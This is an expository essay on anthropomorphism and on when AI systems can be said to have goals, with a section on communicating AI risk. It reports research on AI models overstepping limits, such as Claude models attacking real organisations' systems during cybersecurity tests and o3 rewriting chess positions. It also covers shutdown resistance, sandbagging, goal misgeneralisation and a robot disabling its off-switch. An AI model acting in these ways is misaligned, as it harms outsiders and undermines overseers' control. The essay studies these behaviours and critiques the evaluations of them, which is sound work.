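Researchers may deny in a survey that AI has a mind and still describe it as if it had one. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised fellow AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. A programmer who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott advised him to call it G0034 instead, and see whether he could still convince anyone that it did some part of understanding. Renaming the loop leaves open whether the program understands anything, but stops the name from counting as evidence that it does.

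Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, applies the warning to modern AI. She cites IBM's claim on its website that its Watson program "understands context and nuance in seven languages". She also cites David Silver, who led the development of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as saying it was only towards the end of a match that the program "thought it would win". Mitchell acknowledges that such phrases could be shorthand, but argues that they mislead the public and can unconsciously influence experts too. Her examples show how people in the field talk, but not that talking this way changed what they believed.

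Silver's phrase is also better than IBM's. AlphaGo calculated its chances of winning as it played, so Silver was reporting something definite about the program, whether or not "thought" was the right word for it. IBM claimed a broad ability for Watson without saying what Watson would have to do to show it.

Mitchell says researchers also name their tests after human abilities. When programs outscored people on tests of "reading comprehension", news outlets reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But programs could do well on some of these tests by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions. The name of a test can therefore exaggerate a result even if researchers never describe the program as understanding anything.

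### Shorthand, belief or prediction?

Anthropomorphic language is common in research papers. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) examined the first 100 abstracts from that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Of the 81 that were about language models, 32 used anthropomorphic terms.

*AnthroScore* (2024) measures the habit automatically. The method hides the name of the system in a sentence and uses a language model to estimate which pronouns would fit the gap. The score is

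log(probability of a human pronoun, such as "she" ÷ probability of a non-human one, such as "it")

so a higher score means that the sentence reads more like one about a person. Average scores rose over the years both in abstracts on the preprint server arXiv and in ACL papers. Among the main computing and statistics fields, they were highest in research on language. News headlines scored higher still. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) found that the share of computer science abstracts with anthropomorphic sentences kept growing between January 2023 and October 2024.

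A rising score does not show that researchers increasingly believe in machine minds. Some of the verbs that raise the score are standard terms for what language models do. Researchers may also be describing more human-like behaviour because models have become capable of it. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, only small minorities of AI researchers thought any AI system was self-aware or had emotions.

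*Deanthropomorphising NLP* recommends describing models more literally. It points out that a model turns one sequence of numbers into another using weights set during training, and that anthropomorphic terms are easier to use but less precise. The literal description is correct, but it applies equally to a model that translates well and one that produces nonsense. Dennett adopted the intentional stance towards the chess computer for a similar reason.

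Suppose a paper says that a model "understands negation". Its authors may be using the phrase as shorthand for "scored 94% on our negation test". Or they may be predicting that the model will also handle "not" in kinds of sentence they haven't tried, which other researchers can check. Neither use commits them to thinking that the model has a mind, so someone would have to ask them whether they think it does.

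### What expertise can and cannot show

AI researchers may doubt that skilled tasks need subjective experience because of what they know about the models. Most users see only the character that the developers chose, but a researcher may have seen the same model write as a grieving widow and then, with a different prompt, as a talking squirrel. Someone who has seen this has good reason not to rely on the model's descriptions of its own feelings.

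But people who already think that a machine could do any job without feeling anything may be more attracted to AI research. The AI researchers surveyed included few women and came from several countries, while the public sample was American. Dreksler and colleagues had no comparison group like the humanities scholars in Kelemen and colleagues' study of physical scientists. A survey that followed students of computing and of another subject through their degrees could help separate the effect of training from the effect of who chooses the field.

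AI researchers also have a stake in some of the answers. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which 25% of researchers in the AI industry and 20% of the UK public thought that companies should be allowed to train AI on any publicly available data. Academics who studied AI sided with the public. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 41% of the public agreed that developers should never build AI systems with subjective experience, compared with 17% of AI researchers. It is less clear how self-interest would affect their views on whether such systems exist, because a company might want its products to seem almost human but not want to have to protect their welfare.

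A bias shared by everyone could produce the similar forecasts, but so could similar evidence, or different reasoning that happens to reach the same answer, as with Ann and Ben. The public might also be following the experts. In experiments reported in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, people imagined future AI systems that they could not tell from humans. They rated these systems about as conscious as an ant, but gave higher ratings when experts endorsed the idea that the systems were conscious. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 78% of the public respondents said that the opinions of technical AI experts were very or extremely important in settling the question.

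Deference is probably not the whole explanation, because the public did not know what AI researchers thought. The public's median guess for the researchers' 2034 answer was 50%, twice the real figure, but its own answer was 30%.

A shared bias towards seeing minds does not convincingly explain the answers either, at least those about 2024, since the medians were only 1% and 5%. HADD's defenders could reply that the bias affects first impressions, which people then correct. The survey cannot rule this out, because respondents had unlimited time to think.

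## When is it justified to say that an AI system has goals?

Evidence that people readily see agents can seem to show that AI systems have no goals. If people find agents in moving triangles and empty forests, then someone who says that an AI system wants something may just be projecting a mind onto a machine. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it attacks a belief by explaining how people came to hold it. It has three premises:

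1. People think AI systems have goals because they are generally ready to see agents.
2. This readiness would have led them to think so whether or not the systems had goals.
3. People have no other evidence that the systems have goals.

If all three are true, nobody is justified in saying that AI systems have goals, though the systems might still have them. Similarly, a man who believes there is a burglar downstairs only because he dreamed it has no good reason for his belief, but there may be a burglar downstairs.

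Premise 1 is doubtful, since people looking for walkers among dots leaned towards "absent", and members of the public gave language models low ratings for having intentions. Even if premise 1 is true, premise 2 does not follow, because a biased judge can still be sensitive to the truth. Observer B, who watched the recordings of a bush, leaned towards "yes" but was still three times as likely to report an animal when there was one as when there wasn't, so each report should triple a listener's odds that an animal was there. A report would be worthless only if B said "animal" equally often whether or not there was one.

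The same reasoning applies to goals. Participants in Maij and colleagues' study saw intention about nine times as often in purposeful clips as in mechanical ones, but less than twice as often as in random ones. Seeing intention was therefore good evidence that a shape was moving purposefully rather than bouncing like a ball, but poor evidence that its movement wasn't random.

Premise 2 is most plausible for chatbots. Developers can train a program to write "I want to help" whatever goals it has, if any, and the sentence will impress users regardless. The debunking argument therefore works against someone whose only reason for thinking a chatbot has goals is that it talks like a person, but not against someone with independent evidence. Similarly, if a woman who is terrified of snakes thinks there is one in her cupboard, and a zoologist opens the door and finds it, her fear is no longer a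 reason to doubt her belief.

People can also have bad reasons for denying that machines have goals. One is the fear of seeming naive, which is no better a guide to the truth than a readiness to see agents. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, psychologists once avoided explaining animal behaviour by mental states, partly from fear of anthropomorphism. Researchers have since found complex cognition in crows, octopuses and honey bees.

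### Are fears about AI a projection of human drives?

Some sceptics use a version of the debunking argument against warnings about AI. They argue that humans seek power and fear death because these drives helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Machines have no such ancestors, so on this view, people who expect them to seize power or resist being switched off are projecting human drives onto them.

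The usual reply is that the warning rests on an argument about optimisation and assumes nothing about human psychology. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes the idea, known as instrumental convergence, that a system can best satisfy almost any objective by gathering power and resources. Suppose a delivery robot ranks its plans only by how likely they are to get a parcel delivered. There is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, and it could prevent this by disabling the switch. Disabling the switch makes delivery more likely, so the robot will choose a plan that includes it, even though it has no fear of death.

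This reply is good, but it works only if the robot pursues its goal without restraint. A robot that also gave weight to obeying its owners might leave the switch alone. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* that many ethical principles call for only partial devotion to a goal. It is good to make money, for example, but not by fraud. The argument from optimisation therefore shows what to expect if a system pursues a goal strongly enough. It does not show that any particular AI system is dangerous, because researchers still have to find out whether that system pursues a goal that strongly.

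The sceptics' point about ancestry is also weaker for language models than for delivery robots. Summerfield and colleagues, who criticise much of the research on dangerous AI goals, accept that the models' training data contain many examples of people scheming to deceive others and gain power, and that the models could copy this behaviour. Someone who expects a language model to have human drives may therefore be partly right, even if they are projecting.

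### Agents and devices

Researchers have developed several tests for goals that do not depend on anyone's impressions. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. An observer compares how well two families of explanation predict a system's moves. "Device" explanations are rules that link what the system has just met to what it does next. "Agent" explanations give the system a goal and assume that it usually makes the best move towards it. If the observer starts out thinking that the two families are equally likely, then

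probability of an agent = chance of these moves if an agent ÷ (chance of these moves if an agent + chance of these moves if a device)

Orseau and colleagues compared agent and device explanations for the moves of a triangle on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were about 940 times as likely under the agent explanations as under the device explanations. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, but it counted as a device when it ran in circles.

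When the triangle followed the walls, the calculation also favored treating it as a device, by more than ten million to one. The researchers note that an onlooker might be tempted to say that the triangle wants to avoid walls, but that the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts its moves very well. However, the agent explanations included only four goals, one for each balloon. The calculation showed that the triangle was not heading for a balloon. It did not test the goal of avoiding walls, so it does not show that the onlooker would be wrong.

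The range of explanations also mattered when the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The triangle counted as an agent if the researchers allowed for a change of goal; otherwise, the device explanations did better. Orseau and colleagues accept that their probabilities are subjective in this sense.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it isn't an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. They use this example to argue that observers should not look only at what a system does when deciding whether it is trying to do something.

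Their main example is a mouse standing on ice between two squares. There is a 90% chance that cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. The mouse moves the way it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%

and if it chooses left, the chance is 30%. Now suppose the experimenters change the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. The figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change and wants the cheese should choose left. If it keeps choosing right, it was probably not choosing right *in order to* get the cheese.

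A thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The training process can adapt when actions have different effects, but the trained program usually cannot.

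A language model's settings are also fixed after training, but it can respond to new information while it works. Suppose a user tells a coding assistant that two commands have swapped effects. If the assistant swaps the commands it uses and still gets the tests to pass, it has adapted as the definition requires. A user could run this check in a few minutes, and the result would not depend on how human the assistant sounds.

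### A number for goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer, but a system can also pursue a goal more or less consistently. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision, the measure is

goal-directedness = average of [log(probability the goal-based model gave to the action taken) − log(1 ÷ number of possible actions)]

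The goal-based model assumes that the system favours actions that serve the goal and otherwise acts as randomly as possible. The observer sets the system's competence at whatever level, from none to perfect, best predicts its actions. When there are several decisions, the observer adds up their scores.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and runs towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based model also gives it an 80% chance of doing so. The average logarithm of the probability the model gives to the mouse's actual choice is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. For random guessing it is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always ran to the cheese would score the maximum of 0.69, and one that ran either way at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score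 0.69, because the position of the cheese predicts its choices equally well.

The score depends heavily on which outcome the observer measures. Any system that always responds to the same input in the same way is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. By that standard, a language model would have the goal of writing the words it writes, much as Dennett's lectern could be said to want to stay where it is. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that this would tell us little. Observers need to choose an outcome beyond the text, such as whether a program works. If they choose the wrong one, a system with a strong goal will get a low score, so a low score does not show that a system lacks goals.

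*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this measure, along with attempts to find goals inside a model, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A readiness to see agents could influence which goals people choose to test, but not which of those goals best predicts behaviour. For example, someone might guess from cartoons that a mouse wants cheese, but the measure will still give a score of 0 if the mouse runs at random.

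### Moving the coin

Even a goal that predicts a system's behaviour perfectly may be the wrong one, because two goals can predict the same behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained a program by rewarding it only for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end. The program became good at the game, and the goals "get the coin" and "go right" could have explained its success equally well.

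The researchers then put the coin in random places. A program with the goal "get the coin" would now go wherever the coin was, while one with the goal "go right" would carry on to the end. The program generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end, still dodging obstacles competently.

Counting coins alone would have hidden this, because a program heading right will often run into the coin by accident. In a later experiment, reported in *CoinRun* (2023), a program trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of the levels, and a baseline program got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points could easily have come from the standard program being better at avoiding monsters and lava, so its score doesn't show that it was usually trying to get the coin.

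The original researchers also considered a third possible goal, reaching the wall that had been next to the coin during training. They let the program pass through the wall at the end of the level, and it kept going right in all 114 runs that reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the program that estimated future reward, gave its highest estimates when the player was just in front of the wall. Someone who had looked only at the critic would have concluded that the program's goal was to reach the wall, and would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

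Training can also separate the goals. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made the program much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the program to find coins anywhere.

CoinRun also shows that the formal tests can disagree. A program that keeps heading competently for the wrong place would count as an agent under Orseau and colleagues' test, because a goal predicts its moves better than a simple rule does. It would probably fail Kenton and colleagues' test. If the experimenters swapped the controls for left and right, a program that could no longer learn would presumably press the same buttons and run left. It is justified to say that the program goes right whatever is in the way, but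 the experiments do not support the stronger claim that it would find another way to go right if its controls changed.

### Do language models use all their abilities?

A system can fail at a task because it isn't capable enough or because it isn't trying hard enough. Everitt and colleagues wanted to tell these apart in language models. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities towards a given goal, and calculate it as

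(actual result − result of acting at random) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − result of acting at random)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks, but each measurement was slightly off, so it needed to measure each block several times. Suppose that choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm, that the model would reach 18 cm if it measured as carefully as it can, and that it actually reaches 17 cm. It has gained 2 cm over random choice out of the 3 cm it could have gained, so its goal-directedness is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. A model that was bad at measuring but did its best would build a lower tower and still score 1.

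The researchers worked out what each model could do by giving it parts of the task separately. They tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, and found that most did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

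The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, so the measure seems to reflect something stable about them. But all eight are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. The test also measured only how the models pursued the goal in their instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, in which case a model that measured each block only once may have been pursuing a different goal.

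### Lessons from a chimp

Researchers have also looked for goals that nobody gave the models. Some study "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes these studies as one of the main ways to find out whether AI systems are secretly doing things people don't want. Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, reviewed such studies and argue that many repeat the mistakes of earlier research on whether apes could learn language.

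In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many people took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herb Terrace was hopeful too, until he recorded and counted everything his own chimp, Nim, signed. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's longest "sentence", 16 signs asking for an orange, had no grammar. Terrace proposed that chimps kept signing more or less at random until they got what they wanted.

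Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers on scheming often fail to rule out similarly mundane explanations. In one study, experimenters told models to give wrong answers to questions on dangerous subjects, and the models did. The experimenters presented this as a warning about models that hide their abilities, but the models may simply have been following instructions. In other studies, experimenters told a model to finish a task at all costs and also to shut itself down, and it sometimes kept working. Summerfield and colleagues suggest comparing this with a model that is told to recommend one dessert but also given information that another is better. If the model wavers just as much over desserts, the shutdown result shows only how models handle conflicting instructions.

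Summerfield and colleagues also object to the language of these studies, such as the claim that models "know" when someone is testing them. Researchers based this claim on the models' ability to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations. But a program can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Summerfield and colleagues also compare a language model to an actor, whose willingness to betray friends on stage is no evidence of how they behave at home.

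Much of this criticism is right, and the critics do not claim that scheming is impossible. They accept, for example, that OpenAI's model o3 often cheated at chess, trying to rewrite the positions of the pieces in 74% of its games. Defenders of the research can reply that controls matter less when the aim is to find a counterexample. If a developer says that its model never blackmails anyone, one clear case refutes the claim, though it doesn't show how often the model would blackmail people in ordinary use.

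The comparison with an actor is less reassuring than it seems because, unlike an actor with a prop gun, a language model playing a ruthless assistant may have access to a real email account. While the model plays that role, the character's goals may be the best way to predict what it does. Summerfield and colleagues are right that those goals may not predict what it will do in another role, so researchers need to find out how easily a model takes on the ruthless role and how long it stays in it.

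AI researchers also have an advantage over Terrace, because they can return a model to exactly the same point in a task, change one detail, and run it again many times.

### Mistaken, reckless or pursuing something else?

Anthropic used this method to investigate several cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* revised this explanation, saying that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude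 said it believed".

The most serious incident involved the model Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. It might have been honestly mistaken, or it might have interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. It might also have been willing to continue even if the systems were real, or have been pursuing some goal of its own.

The investigators first checked whether the model could recognise evidence that it was dealing with real systems. They showed each piece of information from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence about 1% of the time. So the model was able to recognise the evidence, but something about the situation had biased its reading.

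They then added signs that the systems were real and reran the model from a point just before it committed to a harmful plan. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. However, it continued to act outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, with or without the added signs. If a mistaken belief fully explained this behavior, that figure should have fallen.

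When the investigators inserted a line saying that the system was live on the public internet, the model gave up that line of attack in every run, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. This suggests that the model was willing to risk real harm when it thought the system might be real, but would usually stop when it was sure. Anthropic calls this recklessness, which describes these results better than "mistake" does. It also describes them better than "malice", since a model that wanted to harm outsiders would have had no reason to stop.

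Another model, which Anthropic uses for internal research, behaved differently in the same kind of experiment. When rerun from the point where it had recognised a real company, it stopped its attack within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. It stopped every time the investigators wrote into its reasoning that the situation was real, and never when they wrote that it was a simulation. Its behaviour therefore depended heavily on how the situation was described in its reasoning. Two models can do similar things for different reasons, and investigators can detect the difference only by changing the circumstances.

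Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had pursued goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they did. This is evidence against the models having goals of their own, but it is not decisive. The edited records still contained the models' earlier harmful actions, so some reruns may only show that a model tends to continue what it has started. Other language models graded many of the results. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, though it has agreed to give the evaluation group METR access to investigate independently.

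The investigators also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Claude Mythos 5 took 234 actions while explicitly calling its environment simulated, and in 19% of these cases, the tools indicated that it was representing the environment as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools sometimes produce false descriptions.

### Which claims need a look inside?

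We can justifiably say that a coding assistant is trying to get the tests to pass if that goal predicts its behavior better than simpler rules and rival goals do, even if we do not know how the assistant works. Langosco and colleagues could say that their program had the goal of moving right without showing that it contained a plan, and they explicitly did not claim that it had one.

Other claims are about the mechanism. A researcher who says that the assistant compares possible outcomes and chooses the best one needs evidence of that process, because a large set of learned habits could produce the same behaviour in every situation tested so far. The difference matters in new situations, where the habits may fail but comparing outcomes may still work.

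Evidence about the mechanism also matters when a system might be hiding a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable, because behaving well may also help a system achieve bad goals. If a helpful system and a deceptive one would both pass a test, researchers have to find a situation in which the two would behave differently, and which the deceptive one would not recognise as a test, or examine the system's internal workings.

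Researchers still need to watch what a system does, even when they can look inside it. The CoinRun program's critic indicated the wrong destination for the program, and the tools that translate internal activity can produce fabricated details. A claim about a hidden goal is much stronger if researchers find a candidate for the goal inside the system, change it, and see the behaviour change as they predicted.

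Evidence that a system has goals does not show that it feels anything. Many chess programs calculate a number for how well they are doing and use it to choose their moves. A programmer can read that number, change it and watch the program play differently, which is about as good as evidence of an internal goal can get. Yet few people would conclude that the program is disappointed when the number falls. If they are wrong, more experiments on how it chooses moves will not correct them, because we lack a theory of feeling and such experiments cannot supply one.

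## How should people be told about AI risks, given how they attribute agency?

A company that thinks its users trust its chatbot too much can change what it tells them or change the chatbot. Which works better depends partly on why people attribute minds to machines. If the impression of a mind is automatic, a warning may change what users say about the chatbot without changing how they react to it, and the company should concentrate on changing the chatbot's design. If users infer a mind from evidence and expectations, then explanations, experience with the chatbot and a different description of it should change both what they say and how they react.

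Reinecke and colleagues use HADD to explain people's reactions to chatbots, but the remedy they propose relies on learning. A teacher would explain how language models work and why people see minds in them. The class would then read an AI-written analysis of *Hamlet*, and the teacher would point out that it discusses a scene that is not in the play. The idea comes from "inoculation" against misinformation, in which people see a weakened version of a false claim together with its refutation. Reinecke and colleagues say that researchers still need to test this approach on chatbots, and in a blog post for the Uehiro Oxford Institute they admit that it "may fail to override the deep tendencies of the human mind".

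### Labels, reminders and warnings

A label identifying a chatbot as an AI seems to have little effect on people who already know it is one. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked about a policy with a chatbot designed to persuade them. Some saw a card stating they were talking to an AI. Others saw the same card with a passage disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent and methods. The label alone made almost no difference. Adding the passage reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3), or about a quarter of a standard deviation.

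Learned inference explains this well, because only the extra passage contained new information. It worked by attributing a goal to either the chatbot or whoever deployed it. A strict rule against describing AI systems in terms of purposes might have removed the only useful part of the warning.

Labels can have a larger effect when people might otherwise mistake a program for a person. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) report a field experiment with 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when the voice chatbot disclosed that it was a chatbot. Presumably some drivers who weren't told thought a person was calling.

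Users of companion chatbots usually know what they are talking to, but New York and California want companies to keep reminding them, according to WUWM (2026). Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo object to such policies in an opinion paper described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They doubt that reminders will do much for people who deliberately seek out a chatbot, and fear that they could make isolated people more distressed. Nobody has shown that reminders cause this harm, but the doubt about their usefulness fits the experiment on persuasion. This does not show which account is right, since a reminder could fail either because the reaction is automatic or because the user has learned nothing from it.

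Warnings that a chatbot makes mistakes have a different weakness, because a user can doubt an answer without checking it or acting differently. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* describes a review that distinguishes doubting an answer, checking it, checking it successfully and acting differently as a result. A company will not find out whether users check answers by asking them whether they believe the warning.

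### Less human-like design

If reactions are automatic, removing human-like features should work better than warning people about them. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested how much these features matter by having 2,400 people in six countries chat with a language model about everyday subjects such as food. All of them knew it was an AI. The most machine-like version had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a neutral, factual tone. The most human-like version had a human emoji and a name such as Alex, varied its response times, used slang, and showed warmth and curiosity about the user.

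People rated the human-like version 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale of human-likeness and sent it more messages. They did not rate it as significantly more conscious, intelligent or competent. In a game with real stakes, they decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, and gave the two versions almost exactly the same amount. The results ruled out a difference in trust of more than a fifth of a standard deviation.

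If a company made its chatbot more machine-like, people might therefore use it less but trust it just as much. The effects may differ between countries, though. Human-like features made Brazilian participants report more trust, while Japanese participants reported less trust in a version with a human-like appearance but little warmth. Each version had only about 100 users per country, so these differences are tentative. People may also react differently when they ask a chatbot about an illness rather than a recipe.

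In Kirk and colleagues' month-long experiment, by contrast, a warm chatbot made people more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. One explanation is that a month is much longer than a single chat. Another is that the warm chatbot claimed to have had experiences, whereas Schimmelpfennig and colleagues instructed theirs not to deceive anyone. If the second explanation is right, developers could keep the friendly tone and the name, and focus on stopping chatbots from making up experiences. An experiment that varied only those claims would show whether this is enough.

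The best reason to try changing what chatbots say about themselves comes from people who have been harmed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that every participant treated the chatbot as sentient. In all but one participant's logs, the chatbot claimed to feel emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. It was 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience in the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest. These users were not typical, and the pattern does not show that the chatbot's claims caused their delusions. But a notice at the bottom of the screen is unlikely to work if the chatbot keeps contradicting it.

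Companies can remove some manipulative features without settling any question about minds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes research by De Freitas and colleagues, who found that when users tried to say goodbye, companion apps sent manipulative messages to keep them talking. One app, Flourish, did not do this, so its competitors could presumably avoid it too.

### Who gets the blame?

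Critics worry that phrases like "the AI decided" shift blame from companies to their products. Experiments on this began with a question about credit. In 2018, the auction house Christie's sold a computer-generated portrait for $432,500 and described it as the creation of an artificial intelligence. All the money went to Obvious, the art collective that had selected and printed the picture. Robbie Barrat, a programmer whose code Obvious seems to have reused with minor changes, received nothing.

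In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) had people read a story about an AI-generated artwork. One version described the AI as a tool that an artist used, and the other described it as an artist. Readers of the second version assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had developed it, and less to the human artist. Their decisions followed the same pattern when they divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the people involved. The two versions also differed in what the AI did, so the wording may not explain the whole effect.

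Petersen and Almor (2025) changed less of the story in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*. They had 122 American students read about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. The students then rated how responsible the program, the company and the patients were on a scale from 1 to 100.

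| Rated responsibility (average) | AI described as an agent | AI described as an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

Average ratings of responsibility hardly differed between the agent and instrument versions, and students who read the agent version held the company slightly *more* responsible. Petersen and Almor reached a different conclusion from statistical models that accounted for experience with AI and the uneven spread of the ratings. In these models, students with little experience of AI blamed the AI more after reading the agent version, which also reduced the blame on the company. This is weak evidence for a general effect, because when a model allows the effect of wording to depend on experience, its main estimate for wording describes people with one particular level of experience, not the average reader.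 The versions also differed in more than grammar, since only the instrument version mentioned "the company's data".

The result for experience is clearer. The least experienced quarter of students gave the AI an average of 59.6, compared with 33.8 for the most experienced quarter. Learned inference would explain this if using AI taught the students to see it as a product. However, most students rated their experience very low, and those who used AI more may have differed in other ways. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no link between how much people had used AI and how human-like they thought a chatbot was.

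Wording may also affect how people read, before they make any considered judgement. In a dissertation that included eye-tracking experiments, Petersen (2025) found that agentive descriptions made it easier for readers to process sentences in which an AI was the subject of a verb that normally needs a living subject. If this finding holds, even quick reactions can change with recent experience. But readers may get used to a phrase without coming to believe that the AI is alive.

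What an AI does seems to matter more than the grammar. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), people read about an AI that hacked into bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much the AI and its user were to blame. The versions of the story differed in who made which choices.

| What happened | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
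|---|---|---|
| The user asked for money and told the AI to hack banks | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose to hack banks | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI decided to seek power and chose to hack banks | 49.4 | 73.2 |

People blamed the AI more when it chose the method, as they probably would a human assistant. They did not blame it even more when it also chose the goal, so a story about a power-seeking machine did not make them excuse the user any more than a story about a reckless machine. They still judged the AI more leniently than a person. When the roles were swapped and a human chose to hack banks after an AI asked for money, people rated the human's blame at about 94.

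In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had either ignored safety test results or failed to run the tests. This reduced the ratings of the user but barely affected those of the AI. People blamed the developer about as much when the AI had chosen to hack banks as when the user had ordered it to, although the developer's misconduct also differed between the two stories. A more technical description of the AI, as a language model and a separate tool that carried out its plans, also shifted blame unexpectedly. In the version where the AI chose the method, the user's blame fell from 49.7 to 28.2.

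These experiments give little support to the fear that agentive language lets companies escape blame, but more consistent evidence that it lets users escape it. However, the researchers asked how responsible a company or developer was only when the story had mentioned one, and most of Carro and Lagnado's stories involved only a user and an AI. A news report that mentions only "the AI" gives readers nobody else to blame. The simplest remedy is to say who built the system, who deployed it and what they failed to check.

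### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Another common worry is that warnings about AI wiping out humanity make people care less about present harms, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none.

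The headlines about existential risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The only sign that they distracted people from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests (*p* = .051). In the third experiment, which was larger, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

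This is good evidence that reading a few headlines does not make people less concerned about other issues, but it does not show whether newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time, neglect present harms when they discuss extinction.

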